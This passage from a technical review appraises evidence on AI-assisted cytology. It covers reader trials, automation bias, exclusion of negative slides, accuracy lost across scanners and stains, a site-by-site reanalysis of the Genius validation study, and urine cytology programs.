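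The software's advice may not account for all of the gain. Cytologists read the slides at a microscope without the software and on digital images with it, so the trial changed two things at once. A third reading, on digital images without the software, would have separated the two effects. The readers also knew when they had assistance and that researchers were studying them, which may have made them more careful than on an ordinary working day.

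### Why better junior readers are not the same as experts

The trial compared the same inexperienced readers with and without the software, so it shows that such readers do better with it. To show that they match experts, researchers would also need experts to read the same slides, and a reference standard that neither group had set. In this trial, the standard was the consensus of senior cytopathologists, and the junior readers still missed one in seven of the slides it classed as abnormal when they used the software. A single senior reader would also have missed some, but the trial did not measure how many.

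In an earlier study, *Improving the Accuracy and Efficiency of Abnormal Cervical Squamous Cell Detection* (2023), Xue, Xu and colleagues tested software with junior and senior cytologists on slides from 3,514 women. With the software, the junior cytologists' sensitivity rose from 53.1% to 81.6% and their specificity from 66.2% to 78.9%. The seniors' specificity rose only from 89.9% to 91.5%, and their sensitivity did not change significantly.

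The juniors improved greatly with the software, but they still called 21% of normal slides abnormal, twice the rate of seniors working without it. A study that tested only juniors would have reported the improvement without showing that their specificity was still well below an expert's.

Xue is the lead author of all three of these reader studies, and other groups still need to repeat them.

### Atypical glandular cells

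Atypical glandular cells (AGC) are a hard category to test because they are rare and experts often disagree about them. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the efficiency and accuracy of an artificial intelligence assistive system*, put AGC at 0.15% to 1% of Pap results, so an ordinary sample of 1,000 slides might include only two or three. Software developers also have few examples to train on. AICyte, the program that Zhang and colleagues tested, was trained on 533,997 labelled cell images, of which 4,312 showed AGC.

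To overcome the shortage, the team selected 485 stored slides from one Chinese hospital, including 185 originally reported as AGC. AICyte showed a gallery of 20 images for each slide. A pathologist with 20 years' experience read every slide under the microscope, then read it from the gallery a month later. Two others, with 15 and 10 years' experience, used only the gallery.

The first pathologist's average reading time fell from 137 seconds to 44. The result changed on 82 of the 485 slides (17%). Since nobody read the slides twice under the microscope, it is unclear how many of these changes were due to the gallery and how many to the pathologist's own inconsistency.

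Follow-up tissue showed adenocarcinoma, or the precancer that leads to it, in 53 women. All 53 had an AGC result both in the original reports and in the combined gallery reading, which required at least two of the three pathologists to agree. Both therefore had a reported sensitivity of 100%.

That figure for the original reports largely reflects how the team chose the slides. Most of the women entered the study because of an abnormal result, so the study was unlikely to include a woman whose glandular cancer the hospital had missed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate sensitivity. The study does show that pathologists could recognise glandular cancer from 20 images when colleagues had already found it on the whole slide. They did so in all 53 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 93% to 100%.

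The mix of cancers limits the result further. Forty-three of the 53 had started in the lining of the womb and nine in the cervical canal. Only one woman had adenocarcinoma in situ, the glandular precancer that cervical screening tries to catch, so the study provides almost no evidence of how well the gallery reveals it.

The gallery reading also gave eight fewer false AGC results among the 211 women whose follow-up found no glandular cancer or precancer. But it combined the opinions of three pathologists, who differed considerably. The most experienced called 184 slides AGC, and the least experienced called 147. A laboratory with only one person reading the gallery would get a single opinion, not the combined result. At least one author was affiliated with Ruiqian Technologies, which makes AICyte.

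### Abnormal cells that readers see but do not recognise

The largest randomised test of assisted reading in routine care, *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), had the opposite result to the 2026 trial. It analysed samples from 72,837 women in Greater Manchester. For 48,271 of them, laboratory staff read the slide twice, once in the usual way and once with FocalPoint or the ThinPrep Imaging System. The more serious result determined each woman's care.

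Assisted reading found 8% fewer cases of CIN2+ and 5% fewer cases of CIN3+ than manual reading. To find out why, two cytopathologists and the trial's laboratory coordinator reviewed the areas the machines had selected on slides from women with CIN2+ whose manual and assisted readings disagreed. The reviewers did not know the result of either reading. In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the abnormal cells but the reader had not recognised them.

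A newer system that only searched better would not have prevented most of those misses. But current software also scores or grades the cells it shows, which may help readers recognize abnormal cells. The gains among junior readers are consistent with that.

Other differences could also explain why the two trials disagree. About 5.5% of the slides in MAVARIC were not negative, compared with perhaps 15% in the 2026 trial, and abnormal cells are easier to overlook when they are rarer. MAVARIC measured disease with biopsies and compared assisted reading with an established screening service. Readers in the 2026 trial had much more room to improve. For a programme deciding whether to adopt assisted reading, MAVARIC has the more useful design, but it tested equipment that is now about 20 years old.

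MAVARIC's readers read an estimated 60% to 80% more slides a day with the machines, but they generally found the work more monotonous than manual reading, which they preferred. Reviewing a gallery of similar-looking cells could well be as monotonous over a full shift, and a short reader study would not detect this.

### Abnormal cells that readers never see

In the 2026 trial, the software alone missed 8.2% of abnormal slides, which is a rough guide to how often a gallery might leave out every abnormal cell. For some of those slides, the gallery may still have shown abnormal cells that scored below the cut-off.

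In mammography, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested software as the first reader and a human as the second. Across 1,760 readings, the second reader missed 45 cancers. The software had also missed 32 of these, and the reader had dismissed the other 13 after the software flagged them. Breast readers can see the whole image, while a cytologist with a gallery sees a tiny fraction of the slide, so the software and the reader might miss the same cancers even more often in cytology.

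With triage, the equivalent error is an abnormal slide that the software classes as normal. FocalPoint can mark slides as needing "no further review", and in MAVARIC it marked 22% of slides this way. The women those slides came from had 3.1% of the detected CIN2+. Kitchener and colleagues considered the "no further review" category very reliable and thought it could save staff time, even with a rapid manual check of the excluded slides. The 3.1% does not include disease that manual reading also missed.

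Newer programs exclude far more slides. In *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists via excluding cytology-negative slides*, software classified 29,625 slides as normal, nearly 70% of the total. Cytologists found ASC-US or LSIL on about 510 of them (1.72%) and nothing more serious. In the Hubei programme that Bao and colleagues studied, cytologists called 0.9% of the re-read normal slides abnormal. Neither figure measures how many patients with normal results had precancer.

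In their 2023 study, Xue and colleagues reported no abnormal squamous slides among the 1,319 (37.5% of the total) that their software excluded. But they appear to have set the cut-off using results from the same slides, which makes a perfect score much easier to achieve. Even without that problem, finding none in 1,319 is compatible with a true rate of nearly three per 1,000. The result also does not cover glandular abnormalities.

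### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it properly. It can lead a cytologist to miss an abnormal cell because the software did not mark it, or to accept a wrong grade because the software suggested it.

The cytology studies give only indirect evidence about automation bias. In the 2026 trial, the junior readers rejected some of the software's correct findings, so they did not accept everything it flagged. They may still have shown automation bias on slides where the software found nothing. A direct measure would count the slides that a reader got right unaided but wrong after seeing incorrect output from the software. A crossover trial provides the data for this count because it produces both an assisted and an unassisted reading of each slide.

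Reading speed is another possible warning sign. In Zhao (2024), *Assessment of Efficacy and Accuracy of Cervical Cytology Screening*, two pathologists used AICyte's gallery on 32,451 cases. They averaged 55 seconds per case over the first 3,000 and 13 seconds over the last 6,000, or about two-thirds of a second for each of the 20 images in a case. Practice or declining attention may explain the change. Sensitivity for CIN2+ was 97.89%, the same as for the original reports, but a single figure for the whole series cannot show whether accuracy changed as the pathologists sped up.

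The best measurement comes from tissue pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a suggestion from software. The experts made half of their estimates in each round under time pressure.

The software improved performance overall, but participants switched from a correct estimate to the software's wrong one at a rate of about 7%. An earlier review found similar rates, 6% to 11%, in other medical specialties. Participants would probably have changed some estimates without any advice, so a fair test in cytology would include two unaided readings to measure how often that happens.

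Rosbach and colleagues also studied anchoring, the pull that a suggested answer exerts even on someone who does not fully accept it. A common way to measure this is the weight of advice:

$$w=\frac{F-I}{A-I}$$

Here $I$ is the person's initial estimate, $A$ is the advice and $F$ is the final estimate. A pathologist who first says 40%, sees a suggestion of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, but in one study, general practitioners judging cancer risk with software gave it about 0.54.

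This formula is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice, so Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates the influence of both together. The software's suggestion affected the final answer nearly as much as the participant's own first estimate did. A cytology program that proposes a Bethesda grade could have a similar effect, particularly for ASC-US, where readers are least sure of their own answer. A gallery without a proposed grade might influence readers less, though they can still infer the software's findings from which cells it shows and the row each appears in.

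Time pressure made participants rely on the software more. It did not make them abandon correct answers more often, but when they did abandon one, their errors were larger. This is a concern for any laboratory that responds to faster reading by assigning each cytologist more slides. More experienced participants relied on the software less. If that is also true in cytology, the junior readers who gain most from assistance may be the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

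### Loss of skill

A cytologist who spends years judging cells in a gallery gets little practice at searching a whole slide. Cytologists still need that skill when the scanner fails, when a gallery looks doubtful, and when a laboratory checks by hand the slides that the software classified as normal.

The closest evidence in cytology comes from training. Tang (2024), in *Integration of AI‐Assisted in Digital Cervical Cytology Training*, tested 104 trainees after a course that used AI assistance. They scored an average of 82 with the software and 68 without it, and took an average of 11 minutes instead of 32. Agreement between trainees also improved, from a kappa of 0.54 to 0.73.

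The 14-point difference shows how much these trainees depended on the software, but not whether it had weakened their own ability. To find out, Tang would have needed a second group who learned without the software and took the same unaided test. Of the 91 trainees who answered a questionnaire, 89 said their ability had improved substantially. They may well be right, since having software point out abnormal cells could be a good way to learn, but their opinion is much weaker evidence than that comparison would have been.

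Experienced cytologists could lose skills that these trainees never had. Measuring that loss would require testing the same people on whole slides without software, once before their laboratory adopts a gallery and again a year or two later.

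## Testing whether results hold in other laboratories

Most laboratories considering buying a reading system must judge it by results from elsewhere. Their slides will look different from those in the published studies, and their staff will use the system differently. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the slides a program was trained on and those it is used on.

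### What changes from one laboratory to the next

The preparation kit matters because a program learns the background of a slide as well as its cells. ThinPrep and SurePath slides look different enough that Lahrmann and colleagues at first needed a separate classifier for each. With an unfamiliar kit, a program may flag harmless clusters as suspicious, which lowers specificity, or miss abnormal cells that look unlike any in its training set, which lowers sensitivity.

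Stain and scanner colour have a more predictable effect. Dark chromatin is one sign of an abnormal nucleus, so a heavier stain or a darker scan tends to raise the scores of normal and abnormal cells alike. More slides then cross the cut-off, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. A paler stain has the opposite effect.

To illustrate the size of the effect of staining with invented numbers, suppose slide scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for normal slides and 2.5 for abnormal ones, and the cut-off is 1.3. A darker stain adds 0.5 to every score, and a paler one subtracts 0.5.

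| Stain | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 88.5% | 90.3% | 0.96 |
| Darker | 95.5% | 78.8% | 0.96 |
| Paler | 75.8% | 96.4% | 0.96 |

The darker stain more than doubles the false alarms, but the AUC stays the same because the slides keep the same order when ranked by score. A study that reported only the AUC would not show this change. Moving the cut-off by 0.5 would fully reverse the increase in false alarms.

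Poor focus is harder to correct because blurred abnormal nuclei look more like normal ones. The scores for normal and abnormal slides then overlap more, and no cut-off can restore the original accuracy.

The mix of disease also affects accuracy, even when the images look the same. *Generalizable Cervical Cancer Screening via Large-scale Pretraining and Test-Time Adaptation* (Jiang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program called Smart-CCS had an overall AUC of 0.965 across 11 centres, but only 0.767 at the centre with the lowest share of abnormal slides (5.5%). The AUC there rose to 0.902 when only LSIL or worse counted as positive, which suggests that doubtful ASC-US slides caused much of the drop. Nitta and colleagues' tomography system also had its lowest AUC at a community screening centre. Hospital collections tend to contain more obvious disease, so they can make a program look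 more accurate than it would be in ordinary screening.

When a person makes the final decision, reading habits also affect the results. If laboratories differ as widely as those in ATHENA did, readers at two of them could look at the same gallery and refer very different numbers of women.

### Measured losses and what recovered them

Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LSA*, collected 20,037 cervical slides from 18 scanners, trained programs on slides from one scanner and tested them on those from the other 17. With an image network called GigaPath, the AUC fell from 0.845 on the training scanner to 0.768 on the others. With another network, H-optimus, it fell less, from 0.878 to 0.822, but accuracy dropped from 82% to 64%. The share of abnormal slides was nearly the same in both test sets (45% and 44%), so it can't explain the drop in accuracy. The cut-off probably no longer suited the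 new images, as in the invented example.

The scanners in that study read different slides, so some of the loss may come from differences in the stain or the patients. Hologic's gallery test avoided this problem by scanning the same slides on three scanners of the same model. The test checked whether each scan's gallery showed cells at least as abnormal as the slide's true grade. FDA reports that pairs of scans agreed 99% of the time on one machine and 96% of the time between machines. Scanners of the same model therefore add a little variation, but far less than Cai and colleagues found.

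Stain normalisation tries to remove colour differences before the program analyses the image. A simple version adjusts each colour channel so that its average and spread match a target:

$$l'=\frac{d_v}{d_i}(l-a_i)+a_v$$

Here $l$ is a pixel's original value, $a_i$ and $d_i$ are the average and standard deviation in the original image, and $a_v$ and $d_v$ are their target values. Stain augmentation can use the same formula with random targets, so the program trains on the same cells in many colours and learns to rely less on colour.

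| Method, with GigaPath | AUC, training scanner | AUC, other 17 scanners |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.845 | 0.768 |
| Stain normalisation | 0.850 | 0.655 |
| Stain augmentation, tile by tile | 0.850 | 0.806 |
| Stain augmentation, whole slide | 0.868 | 0.847 |

Normalisation made the program much worse on unfamiliar scanners. Cai and colleagues attribute this to tile-by-tile processing, which leaves colours inconsistent across a slide. Processing each tile separately can also erase evidence, because a tile full of dark, crowded nuclei would end up with the same average darkness as a tile of pale normal cells. In tissue pathology, *SemaNorm* (2026) reports that conventional normalisation shifted the embeddings of networks that are supposed to tolerate stain differences, which suggests it may change more than colour. Other forms of normalisation may work better, but a laboratory should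 test one before relying on it.

The whole-slide method recovered almost all of the loss. It applies the same colour change to every tile on a slide, using a small network to predict how the change would alter the tile embeddings. This avoids recolouring and reprocessing each slide, which took 80 to 120 hours for just three versions of the training set.

More varied training data can also help. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale cervical precancerous screening via AI-assisted cytology whole slide image analysis*, tested a program called STRIDE on 3,061 slides from ten hospitals that had supplied no training data. An older training method gave a specificity of 35%. Training the cell and slide networks together, on slides from many hospitals, added about 25 percentage points. Adding colour changes chosen to cause errors during training raised specificity to 67%, close to the 72%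 achieved on slides from hospitals that had supplied training data.

The team then ran STRIDE at 105 more centres without further tuning. On 233,509 slides, sensitivity was 98.5% and specificity 62.1%, measured against cytology results rather than biopsies. Sensitivity remained high, but the program would flag about 85,000 of the 223,000 normal slides. It could still save work if cytologists read every slide it flags, as Li and colleagues intend.

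Smart-CCS adapts to unlabelled slides from a new centre before grading them. Together with pretraining on a large collection of cervical images, this adaptation raised the AUC at each of six unfamiliar centres. At five of them, the AUC rose from between 0.81 and 0.90 to between 0.92 and 0.96. At one centre, however, adding adaptation to pretraining lowered sensitivity from 89.5% to 87.1%, even though it raised the AUC from 0.935 to 0.962 and specificity from 88.0% to 95.1%.

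The sixth centre had the lowest AUC, 0.635 before the improvements and 0.880 after them. For this centre, Jiang and colleagues report an accuracy of 79.3%, a sensitivity of 95.0% and a specificity of 81.6% with pretraining alone. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity.

Self-adaptation also gives each laboratory a slightly different program, so a validation study has to test the adaptation process, including what happens when the first batch of slides is unusual.

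These remedies recover much less when two sets of images differ greatly. In *Two-Stage Cross-Domain Cervical Abnormality Screening with Cytopathological Image Synthesis and Knowledge Distillation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) moved a cell detector from one public dataset to another. Its mean average precision, which rewards finding the marked cells and penalises false marks, was 4.6%. Converting the training images to the style of the new dataset raised it to 20.2%, and aligning the networks' internal features raised it to 26.9%. Some of the remaining gap may reflect how annotators marked cells, because the second dataset contains many cell clusters.

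Local recalibration is the simplest remedy, since it changes only the cut-off. Lahrmann and colleagues required two positive tiles to call a cervical slide positive but only one for anal slides, which their training set did not include. They chose the lower cut-off after seeing results from the same 299 patients they used to evaluate it, so it still needs to be tested on new patients.

A laboratory could recalibrate with normal slides alone, which are plentiful. With 400 of them, it could set the cut-off so that 90% score below it and know the specificity to within about three percentage points. But this can hide a loss of sensitivity. In the invented example, suppose blur moves the centre of the abnormal curve from 2.5 to 1.8. Specificity stays at 90.3%, so the recalibration looks successful, but sensitivity falls from 88.5% to 69.1%. The laboratory would need slides from women with disease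 to detect this fall.

### The US study of Genius

Hologic avoids much of this technical variation by restricting what laboratories may use. Its instructions, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), allow only slides prepared on one of three ThinPrep processors and stained with ThinPrep stain, and they require Hologic's own scanner and monitor. The US study behind the system's authorisation therefore mainly tests how results vary with readers and patients.

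The study included 1,994 slides, about 500 at each of four laboratories. The laboratories handled between 4,500 and 329,500 ThinPrep slides a year. At each site, three teams of one cytologist and one pathologist independently read all of the site's slides, first under a microscope, then with the older ThinPrep Imaging System, and finally with Genius. The pathologist saw only slides that the cytologist had called abnormal or unsatisfactory.

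A separate panel of three teams set the reference standard. Two of the three teams had to agree. If no two agreed, the panel's pathologists examined the slide together at a shared microscope. The panel classed 1,960 slides as satisfactory and about 36% of those as abnormal. Three readings of each satisfactory slide gave 5,880 reviews by each method.

| Lowest grade counted as positive | Sensitivity: manual | Sensitivity: ThinPrep Imaging System | Sensitivity: Genius | Specificity: manual | Specificity: ThinPrep Imaging System | Specificity: Genius |
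|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASC-US | 90.1% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| LSIL | 84.7% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| ASC-H | 79.6% | 84.3% | 87.8% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 94.2% |
| HSIL | 74.0% | 77.9% | 81.5% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 94.8% |

At the HSIL threshold, sensitivity was 7.5 percentage points higher with Genius than with manual reading (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 11.4). With Genius, teams correctly identified HSIL or cancer in 64 more of 858 reviews, but made 119 more false calls in the other 5,022. The older ThinPrep Imaging System had a gain of 33 reviews over manual reading, about half as large. A laboratory that already uses the older system should therefore expect a smaller improvement from Genius, 3.6 points on these figures. The lower bound of the confidence interval for that difference is 0.0.

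### The same results site by site

| Site | HSIL+ reviews | Sensitivity, manual | Sensitivity, Genius | Change in points (95% interval) | Specificity, manual | Specificity, Genius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 243 | 74.5% | 79.4% | +4.9 (−2.4 to 12.3) | 95.7% | 93.5% |
| 2 | 231 | 87.4% | 77.5% | −10.0 (−17.0 to −4.1) | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 204 | 54.4% | 83.8% | +29.4 (22.4 to 37.5) | 99.4% | 95.6% |
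| 4 | 180 | 78.3% | 86.7% | +8.3 (0.0 to 15.7) | 96.8% | 93.5% |

Site 3 accounts for 60 of the 64 extra correct reviews. Without it, the net gain is 4 of 654 reviews, or 0.6 percentage points, while specificity falls by 1.9 points. At the LSIL threshold, excluding Site 3 changes the pooled gain of 72 reviews to a loss of two.

Site 2 lost sensitivity at all four thresholds in the pooled table, and the confidence interval for each loss excludes zero. Its readers had the highest manual sensitivity of the four sites at every threshold. They may have noticed things on the whole slide that they could not see in a gallery, or they may have trusted the gallery too much. The results don't show which explanation is right, but other laboratories whose readers are already good could lose sensitivity too.

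The published interval for the pooled gain treats these four laboratories as the only ones of interest, but a buyer wants to know what gain to expect in a different laboratory. If the four are a random sample of laboratories, their average gain is 8.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 18 points to a gain of 34. Because results differ so much between the four sites, they are of very little use for predicting the gain at another, however many slides each site reads. Hologic warns laboratories that performance may vary between sites because of differences in patients and reading practices.

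### Better reading or a lower threshold

Site 3's manual readers were unusually reluctant to call a slide HSIL. They missed the abnormality in 93 of 204 reviews of slides that met that threshold, but made only seven false positive calls in 1,266 reviews of other slides. With Genius, they made 56 false positive calls. A reader who becomes more willing to call slides HSIL will also gain sensitivity and lose specificity, without getting better at distinguishing slides that meet the threshold from those that don't.

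One way to separate the two effects is a measure called $d'$:

$$d'=z(\text{sensitivity})+z(\text{specificity})$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination between normal and abnormal slides. In the invented stain example, $d'$ is 2.5 in all three rows because the stain moves the scores relative to the cut-off but doesn't change the gap between normal and abnormal slides.

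At the HSIL threshold, $d'$ was similar for manual and Genius reading at site 1 (2.4 and 2.3), site 3 (about 2.7 for both) and site 4 (2.6 for both), but it fell from 3.0 to 2.6 at site 2. The pooled values were nearly the same for both methods at all four thresholds. By this measure, Genius led readers to call more slides abnormal without making them better at distinguishing abnormal slides from the rest.

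The calculation assumes that readers' impressions of positive and negative slides vary equally, and it treats the three teams at a site as one reader. If the first assumption holds, site 3's manual readers would have reached a sensitivity of 83% just by accepting the lower specificity. If impressions of HSIL slides vary about 1.4 times as much as impressions of the others, the readers would have reached 76%. A change of threshold would therefore explain 21 to 28 of the 29 points.

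There was also some real improvement at site 3. With ASC-US as the threshold, sensitivity rose from 88.7% to 92.2% and specificity from 92.0% to 92.6%. The manual readers, with their sensitivity of 88.7%, had already noticed something abnormal on most of the abnormal slides, but the panel judged that they had often graded it too low.

If a laboratory's threshold is too high, lowering it can help find disease that the laboratory was missing. But training or feedback might do the same without new equipment, and a laboratory whose threshold is already low has less to gain.

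### Less variation between sites

Manual sensitivity for HSIL+ ranged from 54.4% to 87.4% across sites, a spread of 33 points. With Genius it ranged from 77.5% to 86.7%, a spread of nine points. The spread also narrowed from about 21 points to seven at the LSIL threshold and nine at the ASC-H threshold. A woman's chance of a correct result therefore depended less on which laboratory read her slide. This is a benefit, although part of the narrowing came from lower sensitivity at the best site.

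The effect did not extend to the mildest abnormalities. At the ASC-US threshold, sensitivity varied by five to six points with either method, and the range in specificity widened from 4.9 to 6.6 points.

Individual teams differed more than sites did. With Genius at the ASC-US threshold, the 12 teams' sensitivities ranged from 81.3% to 98.0% and their specificities from 72.6% to 96.8%. One team at site 4 called 27% of the normal slides abnormal, which lowered the site's specificity to 86.7%; the other two teams averaged 93.8%. At site 2, all three teams had a lower sensitivity with Genius than the site's manual average, so the site's drop in sensitivity was not due to a single team.

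The published table of individual results seems to have the counts for sites 1, 2 and 4 in each other's rows. They add up to those sites' totals only after the rows are rearranged.

### Fixed order and an enriched sample

Every team used the three methods in the same order, which could have affected the result even though at least 14 days passed between readings and the slides were reshuffled each time. Sensitivity for HSIL+ rose at each step, from 74.0% to 77.9% to 81.5%, while specificity fell. Better equipment that also made readers less cautious could have produced this pattern, but so could growing familiarity with the slides. More than a third of them were abnormal, and readers who expect disease are more likely to report it. A crossover design, with some readers starting on Genius and others at the microscope, would have separated these two explanations.

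Enrichment affects specificity in a less obvious way. At the HSIL threshold, a false positive is any slide that was called HSIL or worse but that the panel placed in a lower category, including LSIL and ASC-H. Unsatisfactory results also count as positive. The table shows where these false positives came from.

| Panel's result | Reviews | False positives, manual | False positives, Genius |
|---|---|---|---|
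| Normal | 3,753 | 28 | 46 |
| ASC-US | 459 | 15 | 36 |
| AGC | 21 | 12 | 8 |
| LSIL | 579 | 23 | 68 |
| ASC-H | 210 | 62 | 101 |

Of the 119 extra false positives, 84 were on slides that the panel called LSIL or ASC-H, and many of those women would have needed colposcopy anyway. On normal slides, the false-positive rate rose from 0.7% to 1.2%. Most slides in ordinary screening are normal, so the loss of specificity for HSIL+ would probably be closer to 0.5 percentage points than the published 2.4. The 1.3-point loss at the ASC-US threshold comes entirely from normal slides, so that figure should apply better to ordinary screening, provided that readers behave the same way when abnormal slides are rare.

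### The 96 cancer reviews

The panel classed 32 slides as cancer, which gave 96 reviews with each method. Teams called cancer in 64 reviews with each method. They called the slide negative in four reviews with Genius and one under the microscope.

That one review was negative with both methods. In the other three, the same team had diagnosed cancer (twice) or HSIL (once) under the microscope. Three changes in one direction and none in the other could easily happen by chance (P = 0.25), and all three could involve the same slide. The data therefore don't show that Genius misses more cancers, but they are far too few to rule it out. Checking whether the galleries contained cancer cells would be worthwhile, because the remedy depends on whether the program failed to select the cells or the reader failed to recognise them.

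### A procedure for testing across laboratories

Investigators should choose laboratories that differ in factors such as preparation kit, stain, scanner, patients and usual rate of abnormal results. At least one should do routine screening. The differences must not all occur together. If every SurePath laboratory in a study also used a different scanner from the other laboratories, nobody could tell whether the preparation kit or the scanner had caused a loss of accuracy. Circulating one set of slides for every site to scan and read also helps, because differences in the results can't then come from the patients.

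Some laboratories should supply no data until the program and its cut-off are final. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) describes a suitable design for the development stage, using 150 breast cancer cases from three scanners. The researchers trained a model and chose its cut-off on images from two scanners, then scored images from the third, and repeated this with each scanner held out in turn. When a method needed unlabelled images from the new scanner, they fitted it on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. A program like Smart-CCS, which adapts to each centre, needs the same precaution.

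Each site also needs enough women with disease to measure sensitivity. If sensitivity is about 85%, measuring it to within ten percentage points requires 49 such women, and measuring it to within five requires 196. At the rate of disease in the Shanxi programme, finding 49 would mean screening about 8,900 women. Most studies will therefore have to add abnormal slides, but they should measure specificity on an unselected series of slides from the same laboratory. Some of the centres that tested STRIDE supplied only about 100 slides, far too few to measure sensitivity.

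A validation study should report sensitivity and specificity for every site and reader, alongside the same readers' results without the software. It should also recalculate the pooled result with each site left out in turn. In the Genius study, the gain in HSIL+ sensitivity then ranges from 0.6 points (without site 3) to 13.9 points (without site 2). This range is a far better guide to the gain's stability than the pooled confidence interval.

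Before the study starts, investigators should set a minimum performance that every site must meet. For example, they could require the confidence interval for the change in sensitivity at each site to exclude a loss of more than five percentage points. In the Genius study, sites 1, 3 and 4 would have met this requirement for HSIL+, and site 2 would have failed. Investigators should also set a minimum for specificity, because a site could otherwise pass by calling more slides abnormal.

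A floor based on raw percentages would penalize studies with many sites. If ten laboratories all had a true sensitivity of 85% and each tested 50 women with disease, the lowest result would typically be about 77% by chance. A site that falls below the floor should therefore test a second batch of slides. If it fails again, readers from another laboratory should read its images, and its own readers should read images from elsewhere. If both groups do poorly on the site's images, the problem is probably the slides or the scanner. If the site's own readers do poorly on both sets of images, the problem is probably their training or threshold.

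## Evidence from urine, thyroid and other samples

The stain, scanner and patients differ between cervical laboratories, and a program moved from cervical slides to urine or thyroid samples must also handle different cells. Urine contains urothelial cells from the lining of the bladder, thyroid samples contain follicular cells, and fluid from the chest or abdomen contains mesothelial cells, which line those cavities. Each type has harmless changes that look like cancer. Urothelial cells break down as they sit in urine, and irritated mesothelial cells enlarge and clump together much as tumour cells do.

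The slides can also be harder to image. A needle draws blood along with thyroid cells, and many laboratories smear the sample straight onto the glass. This produces the thick, obscured areas that liquid-based cytology largely removed from cervical slides.

Cancer is also far more common among these patients, most of whom have a symptom, a lump or a previous tumour. In two of the urine studies below, 39% and 58% of patients had cancer, whereas 1.4% of women in the earlier screening example had CIN2+. The consequences of errors differ too. A false positive on a thyroid sample can lead surgeons to remove part of the gland. Cancer cells in chest fluid usually mean that the disease has spread, so a false positive there could lead doctors to give up on a cure. A false negative in urine often does less harm because most of these patients have a camera examination of the bladder (cystoscopy) anyway,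 but this safeguard is lost if the software is meant to replace cystoscopies.

Training on cervical slides can help a network read other samples, but not reliably. Liu and colleagues tested this directly by using the same image networks on several kinds of sample and retraining the slide-level part of the program for each. UniCAS, which was trained on cervical slides, did slightly better than DINOv3, a general-purpose network, on cervical slides, but slightly worse on 2,717 slides of chest and abdominal fluid (AUC 0.845 against 0.861). Smart-CCS, also trained on cervical slides, beat DINOv3 on fluid only after the team split each tile's features into groups (0.883 against 0.868).

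### Urine and bladder cancer

Doctors use urine cytology to investigate blood in the urine and to check whether cancer has returned after treatment. The Paris System, introduced in 2016, has four main categories: negative for high-grade urothelial carcinoma, atypical, suspicious, and high-grade urothelial carcinoma. Wojcik (2025), in *The Paris system for reporting urinary cytology*, describes high-grade cancer as the system's main target. Low-grade tumours grow slowly, and their cells look so normal that cytologists usually miss them.

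*Interpretable machine learning for urothelial cells classification and risk scoring* cites a typical sensitivity for urine cytology of only 50% to 75%, even for high-grade tumours, and a specificity near 98%. A program that matches a cytologist on urine may therefore miss up to half of high-grade tumours, but it should almost never give a false positive.

In a large external test, fully automated reading performed about as well as pathologists. UroToday's *AUA 2026* (2026) reports that Masatomo Kaneko's team trained a program on 475 slides from two institutions and tested it on 811 from four others. The reference standard was tissue from surgery, or a year of follow-up without cancer. With its cut-off set to match the pathologists' specificity of 93%, the program had a sensitivity of 49%, compared with 47% for the pathologists. Each missed about 240 of the roughly 470 patients with high-grade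 cancer.

The confidence interval for the difference, estimated from the published figures, is very roughly minus four to plus eight points, so the program would probably meet a five-point margin. However, the team chose the cut-off using the test results, and a single cut-off did not suit every site: sensitivity ranged from 21% to 64% and specificity from 62% to 98%. The pathologists' results did not differ significantly from the program's at any site, though individual sites may have had too few slides to reveal a difference.

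A program can find more cancers if its users accept more false alarms. VisioCyt, a French system, showed this trade-off in a prospective trial at 14 centres. *Artificial intelligence to improve cytology performance in urothelial carcinoma diagnosis* (Lebret, Paoletti and colleagues, 2023) reports an analysis of 319 of the 391 patients enrolled, in which no pathologist checked the software's results.

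| | VisioCyt | Cytology |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all tumours | 80.9% | 45.9% |
| Sensitivity, high-grade tumours | 93.7% | 62.8% |
| Sensitivity, low-grade tumours | 66.7% | 26.1% |
| Specificity | 61.8% | 100% (by design) |

VisioCyt met its sensitivity target but missed its specificity target, which required the whole confidence interval to lie above 75%. It would flag nearly four in ten patients without cancer. Cytology's perfect specificity is uninformative because the study admitted patients to the cancer-free group only if their cytology was negative.

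Some of the 35-point gain in sensitivity also comes from VisioCyt's lower threshold. Cytologists could have lowered their specificity to VisioCyt's by calling extra slides positive at random. That would have raised their sensitivity to 67% if their true specificity is 100%, or to 61% if it is 86%, a figure that Lebret and colleagues cite from earlier research. Choosing the most suspicious slides should work better than choosing at random, so VisioCyt's lead at equal specificity would be at most 14 to 20 points.

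PUCAS, a Chinese program, appears to balance sensitivity and specificity much better. In *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence-based model for detecting urothelial carcinoma*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested it prospectively on 400 patients and found a sensitivity of 89.6% and a specificity of 89.4%. Cytologists called only 96 of the 400 samples suspicious or high-grade, and 154 patients had cancer, so cytology's sensitivity at that threshold was at most 62%. The study's main weakness is that 363 of the patients came from the hospital that had supplied the training slides.

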